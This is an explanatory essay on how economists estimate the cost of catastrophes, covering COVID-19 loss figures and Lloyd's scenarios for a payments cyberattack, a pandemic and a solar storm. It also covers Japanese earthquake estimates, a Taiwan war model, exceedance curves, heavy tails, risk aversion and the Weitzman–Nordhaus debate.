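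Some early estimates of the cost of shutdowns were also too high. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* cites a forecast that the United States would lose just over $2 trillion of GDP in April and May 2020 alone. Real GDP for all of 2020 was less than $800 billion below its 2019 level and about $1.2 trillion below what the CBO had forecast. The same paper cites an estimate by Scherbina that strict suppression cost $35.8 billion a week more than a milder set of measures. Over eight weeks, that extra cost would be nearly $290 billion, about a quarter of the $1.2 trillion shortfall.

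Comparisons between countries give mixed results. Agarwal studied 126 economies and found that restrictions tighter by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between countries) were associated with a further loss of about 7 percent of GDP over the five years. But worse outbreaks may have both led countries to tighten restrictions and reduced output on their own. *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19*, a review of the research, reports that economic models tend to show larger losses under stricter measures, while some comparisons of countries show no clear trade-off.

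The results differ partly because restrictions can prevent losses as well as cause them. If closing restaurants for a month prevents a wave of infections that would have kept customers away for three months, the closure may leave the restaurants better off overall. That depends partly on how long the outbreak would have lasted without the closure, which nobody can observe.

Fear of infection probably caused most of the early fall in American shopping and dining, but its share of the fall in total output is much less certain. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* concludes that the available data are not enough to separate the direct effects of illness on GDP from the effects of restrictions.

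### What government support changes

Government support reduced the output loss, so the published totals understate what the pandemic would have cost without it. The $7.6 trillion estimate of lost output relies on a July 2020 forecast that included the effects of about $4 trillion of support, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. The Congressional Budget Office expected the support to raise output in 2020 and perhaps reduce it slightly in later years, as the support ended and government debt grew.

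The support also had a cost, but it was much smaller than the budget. The Institute for Progress put the total for American relief laws at $4.6 trillion. Most of the money went to households and firms as transfers, which use up no goods or services. About $0.5 trillion paid for medical supplies, staff time and other things that people could have used elsewhere.

Paying for relief also discourages some work and investment, because it eventually requires higher taxes. The Institute for Progress estimated this cost at 10 to 30 percent of the $4.6 trillion relief budget, or $0.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Relief helped the economy recover, so an estimate of the pandemic's cost should account for it, but should not add the whole budget to lost output.

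Poorer countries had less money for support. Agarwal found that richer economies lost less output, and argues that these economies could pay vaccine makers in advance and limit the damage at home. The American recovery is therefore a poor guide to what a similar outbreak would cost a country that can't borrow trillions of dollars.

### Choosing a figure for a planning question

The Institute for Progress range is the best of these estimates for the US government to use in judging what preventing a similar pandemic would be worth. It includes deaths and reflects the actual recovery much better than the 2020 forecast does. A planner should show the mental-health component separately, because it depends heavily on the value assigned to each case. Anyone who prefers a flat value per death can also replace the estimate for deaths. At the US health department's current central value of $14.1 million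 per death, 1.1 million deaths would add up to more than $15 trillion.

An international lender deciding how much to set aside for the next pandemic could reasonably use the IMF's estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost world output. That figure is a forecast, however, and the lender would need to add the value of lives lost. The UN's $8.5 trillion is mainly useful as a record of what economists expected in May 2020. The UN's own scenarios ranged from about $4 trillion to $14 trillion, which shows how uncertain an estimate made during an outbreak can be.

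A health ministry budgeting for hospital care needs a much smaller number. USC researchers writing in The Conversation estimated direct health expenses of $365 billion in a scenario with about 2 million American deaths by mid-2022, and $20 billion in a scenario with 65,000 deaths.

None of the totals can be used to judge whether a particular measure is worthwhile. A government deciding whether to close restaurants or expand testing needs to compare the output and illness it expects with and without the measure. When Cutler and Summers calculated a thirty-to-one return on testing 100,000 people, they counted the 14 deaths and 33 severe cases that the tests would prevent. They did not include any of the $7.6 trillion in lost output, the part of their forecast that later proved most wrong, so that error did not affect their case for testing.

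## Modelling catastrophes that have not happened

Researchers estimate what COVID-19 cost by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without the pandemic. For a future catastrophe, both sides of the comparison are hypothetical, so they write a loss scenario, describing an imaginary event in detail and calculating its cost with an economic model.

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, part of the University of Cambridge's business school, has modelled many such catastrophes. *Scenario Development Methodologies* (Tsang, 2017) describes a project at the centre that studied how likely the world economy is to lose a trillion dollars, and in which scenarios. The project covered 22 threats, from floods to market crashes.

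### From an event to a dollar figure

Most loss scenarios follow roughly the same steps:

1. Describe the event precisely enough to know what it breaks.
2. List what stops working, where, and for how long.
3. Convert the failures into economic shocks, such as a 30 percent fall in car production for six months.
4. Put the shocks into a macroeconomic model, a set of equations linking spending, jobs, prices and trade.
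5. Subtract the resulting GDP from a baseline forecast for each year and add up the gaps.

Suppose a country produces $10 billion of goods and services a day, and electronic payments fail there for ten days. Researchers judge that 30 percent of output depends on customers who pay on the spot, and that half of those sales would still go ahead, in cash or on credit. The outage stops 15 percent of output over the ten days, or $15 billion. If customers later make two-thirds of the purchases they missed, the lasting loss is $5 billion.

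The model then adds the knock-on effects. Shop workers who lost a week's pay spend less, and nervous firms postpone investment. If output runs 1 percent lower for a year as a result, the country loses another $36.5 billion, seven times the loss from the outage itself. The 1 percent is much closer to a guess than the length of the outage, which the researchers can base on engineering.

### An attack on the payments system

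In October 2023 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks, published a scenario it had developed with the Cambridge centre. According to *Lloyd’s systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023), a cyberattack on a major payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years.

The Lloyd's report *Illuminating cyber crime* describes the scenario behind the loss estimate. Attackers hide malicious code in a routine update to software that banks use to verify payments. Within seconds the update reaches tens of thousands of networks. For days or weeks customers can't pay, banks can't clear payments, and lending between banks stops. The attackers also scramble data and divert money to their own accounts, and this damage takes months to find and repair. Distrust of banks and the cost of tighter regulation last for years.

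The researchers then estimated how much each economy would lose, taking account of its online shopping and the productivity of its financial sector. In the scenario, the United States loses $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. Lloyd's measures these losses against a projection of GDP without the attack. In *Counting the economic cost*, the damage is worst in the first year, and the world economy fully recovers by the third.

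The total loss depends heavily on how quickly output recovers. If the shortfall halves in the second year and disappears by the third, a total of $3.5 trillion implies a first-year loss of about $2.3 trillion, or roughly 2 percent of world output. If the same first-year loss faded steadily over five years, the total would be $7 trillion.

The world produces about $350 billion of goods and services a day. By a rough calculation, an outage that stopped 15 percent of that, as in the example above, would have to last about six weeks to cost $2.2 trillion, the loss in the mildest version of the scenario. An attack that cut off payments for only a few days would therefore have to cause very large losses afterwards to cost trillions.

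### What the $3.5 trillion averages

The $3.5 trillion is the average loss across three versions of the attack, weighted by their probabilities. The table gives the figures from Lloyd's press release, except for the middle loss, which is calculated from the others.

| Severity | What the attack does | Probability | Five-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Stops payment platforms and other key systems | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
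| Severe | Spreads ransomware that copies itself, with a massive data breach | 0.50% | About $9 trillion |
| Extreme | Also corrupts transaction records and their backups | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

The three probabilities add up to 3.94 percent, so the average is

(3.32 × 2.2 + 0.50 × 9.1 + 0.12 × 16) / 3.94 ≈ 3.5

in trillions of dollars. The mildest version has 84 percent of the weight. (Lloyd's puts its loss at $2.2 trillion in the press release and at $2.3 trillion in *Counting the economic cost*, a difference too small to matter here.)

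The $2.2 trillion version of Lloyd's cyberattack scenario has a probability of roughly 3.3 percent, and the probability of any of the three versions is 3.94 percent. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* wrongly attached the 3.3 percent figure to the $3.5 trillion loss.

Lloyd's is also unclear about what period its probabilities cover. It describes 3.32 percent as the chance over the next five years, but also calls the event "1 in 30-year". An event that happens once in 30 years on average has a 3.3 percent chance each year and about a 16 percent chance over five years. The same ambiguity affects the expected loss, which is about $140 billion ($3.5 trillion multiplied by 3.94 percent). In the glossary on its methodology page, Lloyd's calls this kind of figure an "average annual loss" but defines the probability behind it as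 a five-year one. If the probabilities cover five years, the expected loss is about $28 billion a year.

### The same method for a pandemic and a solar storm

*Lloyd's human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (2024) comes from the same partnership and also averages the losses across three levels of severity. Those losses range from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, or 1.1 to 6.4 percent of world GDP over five years.

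In *The economic impact*, from Lloyd's, recovery takes longer in the more severe scenarios. The shock lasts two years in the mildest scenario and about five in the middle one. In the worst, output may not return to its baseline within the five years modelled. The $41.7 trillion estimate excludes any loss after the fifth year, so it may be too low even as an estimate of lost output.

The total also excludes the value of lives lost. In the worst version, the disease kills more than 5 percent of those who catch it. If it infected a tenth of the world's population, it would kill about 40 million people. At the OECD's global value of $2.7 million per death, those deaths would add roughly $110 trillion, more than twice the lost output.

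The average of $13.6 trillion is close to the IMF's figure of $13.8 trillion for output lost to COVID-19, but the match does little to confirm the model. The researchers used COVID-19 data to set the size of the shocks, and the average includes outbreaks much milder and much deadlier than COVID-19.

A solar storm is a burst of radiation and charged particles from the Sun that can overload power grids and disrupt satellites. *Lloyd's highlights risk of extreme space weather* (2025) puts the average loss from a hypothetical solar storm at $2.4 trillion, with a range from $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion. Lloyd's web page for the scenario, *Counting the economic cost*, gives a recovery time of two years for the mildest storm and up to four years for the others.

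The researchers estimated how often such storms occur, partly from records of solar flares since 1976 and partly from studies of extreme storms like the Carrington event of 1859. They then rated each city's exposure, mainly by its distance from the Earth's magnetic poles, and used expert judgement to rate how well each country's power grid would cope.

### One earthquake and two totals

The Japanese government and the Japan Society of Civil Engineers have both estimated the cost of a huge earthquake in the Nankai Trough, a seabed fault zone off Japan's Pacific coast. The Society's estimate is five times the government's.

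The government's estimate consists mainly of property damage. *南海トラフ巨大地震対策検討ワーキンググループ 報告書 概要*, a summary of a working group's report from Japan's Cabinet Office, puts property damage at 224.9 trillion yen and lost economic activity at 45.4 trillion. The total is 270.3 trillion yen, which Reuters converted to $1.81 trillion in a story carried by Firstpost. Others, including the Japan Science and Technology Agency, quote about 292 trillion yen for the same earthquake. The extra 22 trillion appears to be the cost of broken transport links, a separate item in the government's 2019 report on the earthquake.

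The Society started from the government's estimate of the damage but counted lost output over a much longer period. It assumed that the economy would take about 22 years to recover, based on experience since the Tohoku earthquake of 2011. Mothership's *Nankai Trough megaquake with around 80% chance of occurring within 30 years* (2025) reports a total of 1,470 trillion yen, or almost $10 trillion.

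If the Society's total includes the destroyed property, lost output makes up about 1,245 trillion yen of it, or 57 trillion a year. The government's figure for lost activity and transport is 67 trillion. The yearly losses are therefore similar, and the fivefold gap between the two estimates comes almost entirely from how many years the Society counts.

Twenty-two years of losses may be too many, because after 2011 the rest of Japan kept producing, and some firms elsewhere presumably gained customers that the damaged region lost. But a Nankai earthquake could cause strong shaking or high tsunamis in areas where about half of Japan's population lives. The rest of the country would then be much less able to make up for the loss, so a recovery time taken from 2011 could also be too short.

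The government estimates up to 298,000 deaths but doesn't include a monetary value for them in its damage total. Valuing each death at $7 million would add about $2.1 trillion, more than doubling that total. The often-quoted 80 percent chance over 30 years applies to any earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 in the zone, while the damage estimate is for the largest one, which is much less likely.

### A war over Taiwan

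Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of GDP. A blockade of the island without a war would cost 5.3 percent.

The most important link is computer chips. Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that run phones and data centres. Bloomberg assumes that factories which need chips cut production in line with the shortage. Under a blockade, production falls by 60 percent in advanced electronics and by 30 percent in other industries that use chips, such as cars. A war also stops China's chip exports and disrupts shipping, so production outside China falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and by 65 percent in the other industries.

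The economists then use input-output tables, the method described earlier for following a shutdown through suppliers, to estimate how much business would be lost by firms such as metal producers. They add the effects of a complete halt to US–China trade, high tariffs between China and America's allies, damage to port traffic, and a financial panic. For each industry, they compare the loss from missing chips with the loss from missing export orders and count only the larger, so that a car isn't counted twice when the factory lacks both the chips to build it and a foreign buyer.

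Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 percent of world output. Even if they all closed for a year, the direct loss would be a little over half of Bloomberg's total. The rest of the estimate depends on how far the damage spreads through suppliers, trade and financial markets, which is harder to predict than the chip shortage itself.

Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible but counts a full year of losses "for simplicity, and comparability" with its other reports. If losses rose in proportion to time, a three-month war would cost about $2.7 trillion. The actual loss would probably be larger, because restarting idle chip plants could take months and replacing destroyed ones would take years. Bloomberg's total also excludes losses after the first year.

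The table gives the duration behind each estimate. The Lloyd's figures are averages, with the range in brackets.

| Scenario | Loss | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on payments (Lloyd's) | $3.5 trillion ($2.2–16 trillion) | Recovery by year three |
| Pandemic (Lloyd's) | $13.6 trillion ($7.3–41.7 trillion) | Recovery in two years, five years or longer; count stops after five |
| Solar storm (Lloyd's) | $2.4 trillion ($1.2–9.1 trillion) | Recovery in two to four years |
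| Nankai earthquake (government) | About $2 trillion | Mostly destroyed property; lost output equals about six weeks of Japan's GDP |
| Nankai earthquake (Society of Civil Engineers) | Almost $10 trillion | Recovery in about 22 years |
| War over Taiwan (Bloomberg Economics) | $10.6 trillion | One year of war; later losses not counted |

### Testing the assumptions

In a sensitivity test, researchers change one assumption and recalculate the total. When Bloomberg Economics assumed that all chip-dependent production stops, the estimated loss from a war rose from 9.6 percent of world GDP to more than 15 percent. In the 2024 version of the estimate, the same test raised the loss from 10.2 to 14 percent. Bloomberg notes that stockpiles could reduce the loss, but it gives no figure for a shorter war or better substitutes, so the published tests give little indication of how much lower the loss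 could be.

Changing one assumption at a time also understates the uncertainty. The $5 billion loss in the payments example depends on the share of output that stops, the length of the outage and the share of sales that never return. If each of these could be half or twice the central guess, the loss could range from about $0.6 billion to $40 billion.

Estimates also depend on which past disaster is used as the model. In 2018 the Society of Civil Engineers modelled a major earthquake under Tokyo on the 1995 Kobe earthquake and estimated 731 trillion yen in lost output. Jiji Press' *首都直下地震で1000兆円 資産と経済活動の被害推計* (2024) reports that the Society raised this by about 30 percent, to 954 trillion yen, after switching to the 2011 earthquake.

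Modellers can test parts of a scenario against smaller past events. In 1989 a solar storm cut power in Quebec for 12 hours and caused hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. The mildest storm in Lloyd's scenarios costs more than a thousand times as much, so it would have to involve far longer or wider blackouts. In May 2024 New Zealand's grid operator switched off some circuits before a severe storm and avoided any effect on the electricity supply. Preparation can evidently prevent some damage, so a model that leaves out preparation will overstate the loss.

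The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 tested how well the world copes when it loses a major source of an essential good. The IMF estimates that other supplies and lower oil use cut the loss by about two-thirds. Chips are harder to replace than oil, because a phone designed for one factory's chips usually can't use another's. But if substitution cut the loss of chips by even half as much, Bloomberg's total would fall by trillions of dollars.

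### Three objections

Almost nobody can check these totals, because there is no actual loss to compare with the model if the event never happens. When something similar does happen, researchers usually use it to update the model, so it no longer counts as an independent test.

Forecasts made during real disasters have a discouraging record. In July 2020, with months of pandemic data available, the Congressional Budget Office published a forecast that implied output losses through 2024 two to four times as large as later estimates. Modelling a catastrophe that has not happened requires guessing the event as well as its consequences, so an error at least that large would not be surprising.

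People also choose the severity levels and their probabilities by judgement, especially for unprecedented events. Lloyd's describes all three cyberattacks it models as "yet to occur". Raising the chance of the extreme attack from 0.12 percent to 1 percent would raise the average loss from $3.5 trillion to nearly $6 trillion. An earlier Lloyd's scenario, an attack on a cloud-computing provider, had average losses of only $4.6 billion to $53 billion, according to Reuters reporter Suzanne Barlyn.

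The loss estimated for the mildest pandemic scenario looks especially high for the event described. Lloyd's *Human pandemic* describes a localised epidemic, with SARS and MERS as precedents, and gives a loss of $7.3 trillion, more than half of what the IMF estimated for COVID-19. SARS is usually thought to have cost the world tens of billions of dollars. The scenario may be meant to represent a much larger epidemic, but then SARS is a poor precedent.

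The cyberattack scenario is also open to doubt. The Record points out that attackers would have to break into several independent systems, run by different organisations, at the same time. The British government's worst case involves an attack on a single network, and the government gives even that only a "remote chance". *Counting the economic cost* largely concedes this, noting that most payment companies run their own software with few shared parts, so only an extremely sophisticated attack could spread through all of them.

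Finally, insurers can gain from alarming figures. More than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums go through Lloyd's, and its announcements of the pandemic and solar-storm scenarios also advertise relevant kinds of insurance. Engineers can gain too. The Society of Civil Engineers estimates that spending at least 21 trillion yen on stronger roads, ports and buildings would prevent 369 trillion yen of losses from a Tokyo earthquake, and its members would design much of that work.

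An insurer's interest in selling cover is a reason to check its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the figures are too high. Insurers also have a reason not to exaggerate, because they may be unable to cover a risk that could cost trillions. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, Lloyd's led an effort to revise the clauses that exclude war from cyber policies. An insurer that wanted only to frighten customers would also be unlikely to publish the reasons why the attack is difficult.

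### What a scenario is good for when the total is unreliable

Lloyd's defends scenarios as a way to think about plausible futures "rather than attempting to accurately predict individual outcomes". This is a good reason to build scenarios, but a weak reason to put $3.5 trillion in a headline.

Writing a scenario requires working out what depends on what. The shipping company Maersk learned this during the NotPetya cyberattack, when it lost contact with half its servers. It recovered crucial data only because a power cut had knocked its Ghana office offline, which protected a copy of the directory that its network relied on. A company that asks beforehand how it would rebuild if every connected computer failed can discover that it needs an offline copy, without knowing whether the attack would cost the world $100 billion or $10 trillion.

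Scenarios can also help to compare precautions, even when every loss is too high. Jiji Press reports the Society's estimates for strengthening sea walls around three Japanese bays against an extreme storm surge:

| Bay | Cost of stronger walls | Output loss prevented | Loss prevented per yen spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 0.5 trillion yen | 39 trillion yen | 78 |
| Ise | 1.3 trillion yen | 28 trillion yen | 22 |
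| Osaka | 0.9 trillion yen | 27 trillion yen | 30 |

If the model overstates all three losses by a factor of ten, Tokyo's walls still prevent the most damage per yen. The ranking could change if the errors differ between the bays, for example because factories around one bay would recover faster. The ranking also assumes that the three surges are equally likely. Tokyo's return of 78 to 1 applies only if the surge comes.

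## Adding probabilities and deciding how much to spend on prevention

Suppose the extreme storm surge that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers modelled for Tokyo Bay has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. Sea walls that cost 500 billion yen would prevent 39 trillion yen of losses in the surge, which is an average saving of 39 billion yen a year. At a 5 percent discount rate, those annual savings are worth 780 billion yen today, so the walls are a good investment. If the chance is only 1 in 2,000, the savings are worth 390 billion yen, which is less than the walls cost.

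### Building and reading an exceedance curve

A single probability is enough for a surge of one size, but most kinds of catastrophe vary in size. Insurers describe them with an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability of a loss at or above any given amount.

The simplest way to estimate the yearly probability of a loss of at least a given size is to rank past losses. Suppose that in the last 50 years a country had five disasters costing $100 billion or more, with losses of $500 billion, $250 billion, $167 billion, $125 billion and $100 billion. Five disasters in 50 years suggest a yearly probability of 10 percent for a loss of at least $100 billion. Two of them cost at least $250 billion, which suggests 4 percent for a loss of that size or larger, and one cost $500 billion, which suggests 2 percent.

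This record contains no trillion-dollar loss, so it gives no direct estimate of how likely one is. Researchers can fit a curve to the recorded losses and extend it, simulate thousands of years and count those with a loss that large, or assign probabilities by judgement. The three versions of Lloyd's payments-attack scenario form a crude exceedance curve, with a 3.94 percent chance of losing at least $2.2 trillion, 0.62 percent for about $9 trillion and 0.12 percent for $16 trillion.

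The return period of a loss is 1 divided by its yearly probability, so a loss with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has a return period of 100 years. Such losses need not arrive at regular intervals. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one "100-year" loss is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent.

The expected annual loss is the average loss per year, with every possible loss weighted by its probability. It equals the area under the exceedance curve, because the average in dollars is the chance of losing at least one dollar, plus the chance of losing at least two, and so on up to the largest possible loss. The curve shows each of these chances, and adding them gives the area under it.

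An insurer also needs to survive a year much worse than average. European Union rules require it to hold enough capital to absorb its 1-in-200-year loss, which it has only a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding in the next year. Suppose two insurers each have a 1-in-200-year loss of $2 billion, but one has contracts that limit its losses to $3 billion, while the other could lose $50 billion. Both need the same capital under this rule. The average loss beyond the 1-in-200 point would reflect the difference between them. Swiss regulators use an average of this kind, taken over the worst 1 percent of years.

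### How a heavy tail changes the average

The Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a common choice for extending an exceedance curve to losses larger than any on record:

P(*L* > *x*) = *p* × (*m* / *x*)ᵃ, for *x* ≥ *m*

*L* is the year's loss, *m* is the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe, *p* is the yearly probability of exceeding *m*, and *a* is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times rarer with an exponent of 2, ten times rarer with an exponent of 1, and five times rarer with an exponent of 0.7.

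Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of a loss above $100 billion, and no loss can exceed $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of world output. If *R* is the largest loss divided by the smallest, here 1,000, the expected annual loss is

*p* × *m* × [1 + (*R*¹⁻ᵃ − 1) / (1 − *a*)]

or *p* × *m* × (1 + ln *R*) when the exponent is exactly 1. The product of *p* and *m* is $10 billion, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so an exponent of 1 gives about $79 billion a year.

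| Tail exponent | Chance of a loss above $1 trillion | Chance of a loss above $10 trillion | Expected annual loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Average loss beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.5% | 0.02% | $37 billion | $0.9 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | $79 billion | $2 trillion | $9.8 trillion |
| 0.7 | 2% | 0.4% | $241 billion | $7.2 trillion | $36 trillion |

The chance of a loss above $100 billion is the same in every row, but the expected annual loss is more than six times as large in the last row as in the first. With an exponent of 1, losses larger than the 1-in-200-year loss account for over 60 percent of the expected annual loss, and nine years out of ten have no catastrophic loss.

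The expected loss also depends on the assumed maximum. Without a maximum, the average loss is infinite if the exponent is 1 or less. Real losses are finite, so the formula must stop applying at some point, but it is hard to say where. Raising the maximum from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion increases the expected annual loss from $37 billion to $39 billion with an exponent of 1.33, from $79 billion to $102 billion with an exponent of 1, and from $241 billion to $505 billion with an exponent of 0.7.

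### Why a short record cannot settle the exponent

The five disasters in the ranked list fit an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.7, a typical list would be about $1 trillion, $370 billion, $207 billion, $138 billion and $100 billion. The two lists differ mainly in the size of the largest disaster, so the choice between $79 billion and $241 billion a year depends mostly on one event.

The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With five events and an estimated exponent of 1, the standard error is 0.45, so 0.7 and 1.33 are both within one standard error of the estimate. Distinguishing an exponent of 1 from 0.7 with reasonable confidence takes about 44 events. If one occurs every ten years, that requires more than four centuries of records, during which medicine, buildings and the size of the economy would all have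 changed.

Averaging past losses is worse because it usually gives too low a number. If the exponent is 1, there is a 60 percent chance that 50 years pass without a trillion-dollar loss. A planner who averaged the losses in such a period would typically get about $23 billion a year, less than a third of the true figure.

### How often pandemics happen and what they cost per year

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, used the unusually long record of epidemics to estimate the expected annual loss from influenza pandemics. Their estimate was about $500 billion, or 0.6 percent of world income.

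They divided pandemics into moderate and severe ones. Six moderate pandemics since the 1700s had each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of the world's population, equivalent to 2 million to 6 million people in 2017. The severe case, the influenza pandemic of 1918, killed at least 20 million people, or 1.1 percent of the population, and probably many more, since records from India alone show 14 million deaths. They cited an estimate that an outbreak on that scale has a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of happening each year, which came from a model built for the insurance industry.

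Fan and colleagues then fitted a heavy-tailed exceedance curve with an implied exponent of about 1.33. They estimate that severe pandemics kill an average of 0.93 people per 10,000 each year and moderate ones 0.05. Multiplying the sum by a world population of 7.35 billion gives about 720,000 expected deaths a year. Severe pandemics account for 95 percent of these deaths, so an agency that prepared only for moderate ones would leave out most of the expected loss of life.

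Deaths also make up most of the $500 billion. Earlier studies put the expected loss of income at $80 billion a year, which leaves roughly $420 billion for deaths, or a little under $600,000 each. The value per death is low partly because only 28,000 of the 720,000 expected deaths are in high-income countries. At the OECD's global value of $2.7 million per death, the total would be about $2 trillion a year.

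The $80 billion for lost income now looks too small as well. It is based partly on a World Bank study, which estimated that a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would cut world GDP by about 5 percent. COVID-19 killed about 0.2 percent of the world's population, a much smaller share than the 1918 pandemic did, yet the IMF estimated that its economic losses over five years added up to roughly 15 percent of one year's world output.

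In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled data on 395 epidemics of all kinds between 1600 and 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and modern drugs had changed how epidemics end. For each epidemic with a known death toll, they calculated intensity, the number of deaths per year divided by the world's population. The intensities followed a distribution with a Pareto tail (exponent 0.71) much heavier than the one Fan and colleagues used.

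The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries, so the researchers kept the curve fixed and let the frequency change. At the frequency of 2000 to 2019, an epidemic at least as intense as that of 1918 would occur once every 400 years on average, with a 95 percent interval of 332 to 489 years, and one at least as intense as COVID-19 would occur once every 59 years. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, which the researchers consider consistent with recent trends, the average for 1918 would fall to once every 127 years.

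These return periods are less certain than the intervals suggest. Marani and colleagues calculated the intervals by randomly changing each historical intensity by up to 50 percent, which accounts for errors in the records but not for the small number of epidemics. Only 151 epidemics were intense enough to be used in fitting the curve. With a sample that small, a standard formula gives a range of about 0.56 to 0.98 for the exponent, even if the records were perfect.

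The journal published a correction in 2023, *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. One copy of the abstract by Marani and colleagues gives a return period of 879 years for a 1918-like epidemic, with an interval of 730 to 1,081 years, which doesn't overlap with the original interval. These may be the corrected figures.

The return period of a 1918-like pandemic could therefore be anywhere from 100 to 879 years. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that such a pandemic would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015. At $2.7 million per death, that is a loss of $57 to $89 trillion. The expected annual loss is then between $65 billion (the smaller loss divided by 879 years) and $890 billion (the larger divided by 100). Most of this range comes from not knowing how often such a pandemic happens.

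To help compensate for the short historical record, newer models simulate how viruses emerge and spread. *Global health 2050* describes work by Madhav and colleagues, who simulated tens of thousands of possible pandemics, starting with how a virus passes from animals to people. Simulations can include outbreaks that never happened but easily could have. However, the results depend on assumptions about these processes, which researchers must also base on limited data.

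### What a precaution is worth

If a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $100 billion. A programme that cuts the risk by a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, reduces that expected loss by $10 billion a year. By the basic cost-benefit test, the programme is worth running if it costs less than $10 billion a year.

To decide how much to spend on prevention, a planner needs to multiply the loss by the amount by which the programme would reduce its probability. That reduction is often the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the programme has only an even chance of working, it is worth $5 billion a year, or more if it also reduces the damage from smaller disasters.

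The basic test treats a 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion as no worse than losing $100 billion for certain. Most people would disagree, because money matters more to them when they have less of it. Someone living on $50,000 a year who loses $5,000 might give up a holiday, but someone who loses $45,000 may be unable to pay for food and rent. Economists often represent this with the utility function

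*U*(*C*) = *C*¹⁻ᶯ / (1 − η)

where *C* is consumption and η measures risk aversion. When η is 2, utility is −1/*C*, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that economists usually put η between 2 and 5.

The table shows what a world with $100 trillion of yearly consumption would pay each year to remove each of three risks. All three have an expected annual loss of $100 billion.

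| Loss | Yearly probability | Worth paying if η = 2 | Worth paying if η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1% | $111 billion | $117 billion |
| $50 trillion | 0.2% | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| $90 trillion | 0.11% | $990 billion | $5.1 trillion |

Risk aversion adds only 11 to 17 percent to the value of preventing a $10 trillion loss, so the programme that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth about $11 billion instead of $10 billion. If the loss is nine-tenths of everything, risk aversion multiplies the value of prevention by ten or even fifty.

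These numbers assume that everyone loses the same share of their consumption. If the $10 trillion loss instead falls entirely on people who together consume $20 trillion, each loses half. With η at 2, removing the risk is worth nearly $200 billion to them. Insurance and foreign aid can spread such a loss, but after a global catastrophe few people may be able to afford to help.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

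Heavy tails and risk aversion reinforce each other, because the worst outcomes are fairly likely and also count for more. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that together they can make the expected harm infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem. (He speaks of "fat" tails, and uses a broader definition than the Pareto formula.)

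Suppose consumption will grow or shrink by an uncertain percentage that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A bell curve has a thin tail, so a collapse is extremely unlikely. But researchers have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations, and it may be much wider than it looks. To allow for that, they average over many bell curves, some of them very wide, and the average has a heavy tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

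Weitzman then asked how much people today would give up to have one more unit of consumption in that uncertain future. The extra unit is worth more in futures where people are poorer. Worse collapses are less likely, but the value of the extra unit rises faster than the probability falls, so its average value grows without limit as worse collapses are included.

He got a finite answer for how much society should spend by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum, which he linked to the value of a statistical life (VSL). If the VSL is 100 times yearly consumption and η is 2, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's consumption. Raising the value to 1,000 times yearly consumption, to represent the loss of a civilisation, lowers the minimum to about 0.1 percent. The answer depends heavily on this minimum, which nobody knows how to choose.

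For climate change, he used a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, though he called these estimates "wildly-uncertain". His argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If analysts exclude the most extreme outcomes because their probabilities are speculative, they may leave out most of the expected harm.

### How Nordhaus answered

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. With Weitzman's utility function, losing all consumption is infinitely bad, so society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

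He also pointed out that the theorem does not consider the effect of any policy. The expected harm from asteroids might be infinite, but if no programme could stop the largest ones, they would make no difference to the choice between programmes. Cost-benefit analysis needs only the change in expected harm that a policy makes, which can be finite even when the total expected harm is infinite.

Nordhaus then tested whether economic disasters have heavy enough tails for the theorem to apply. He looked for large declines in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in about 11 percent of the periods, and by more than half in about 1 percent. Across different samples, he estimated tail exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. In his simplified version of the theorem, the expected value becomes infinite only if η is at least 1 plus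 the exponent. With an exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people's actual risk aversion.

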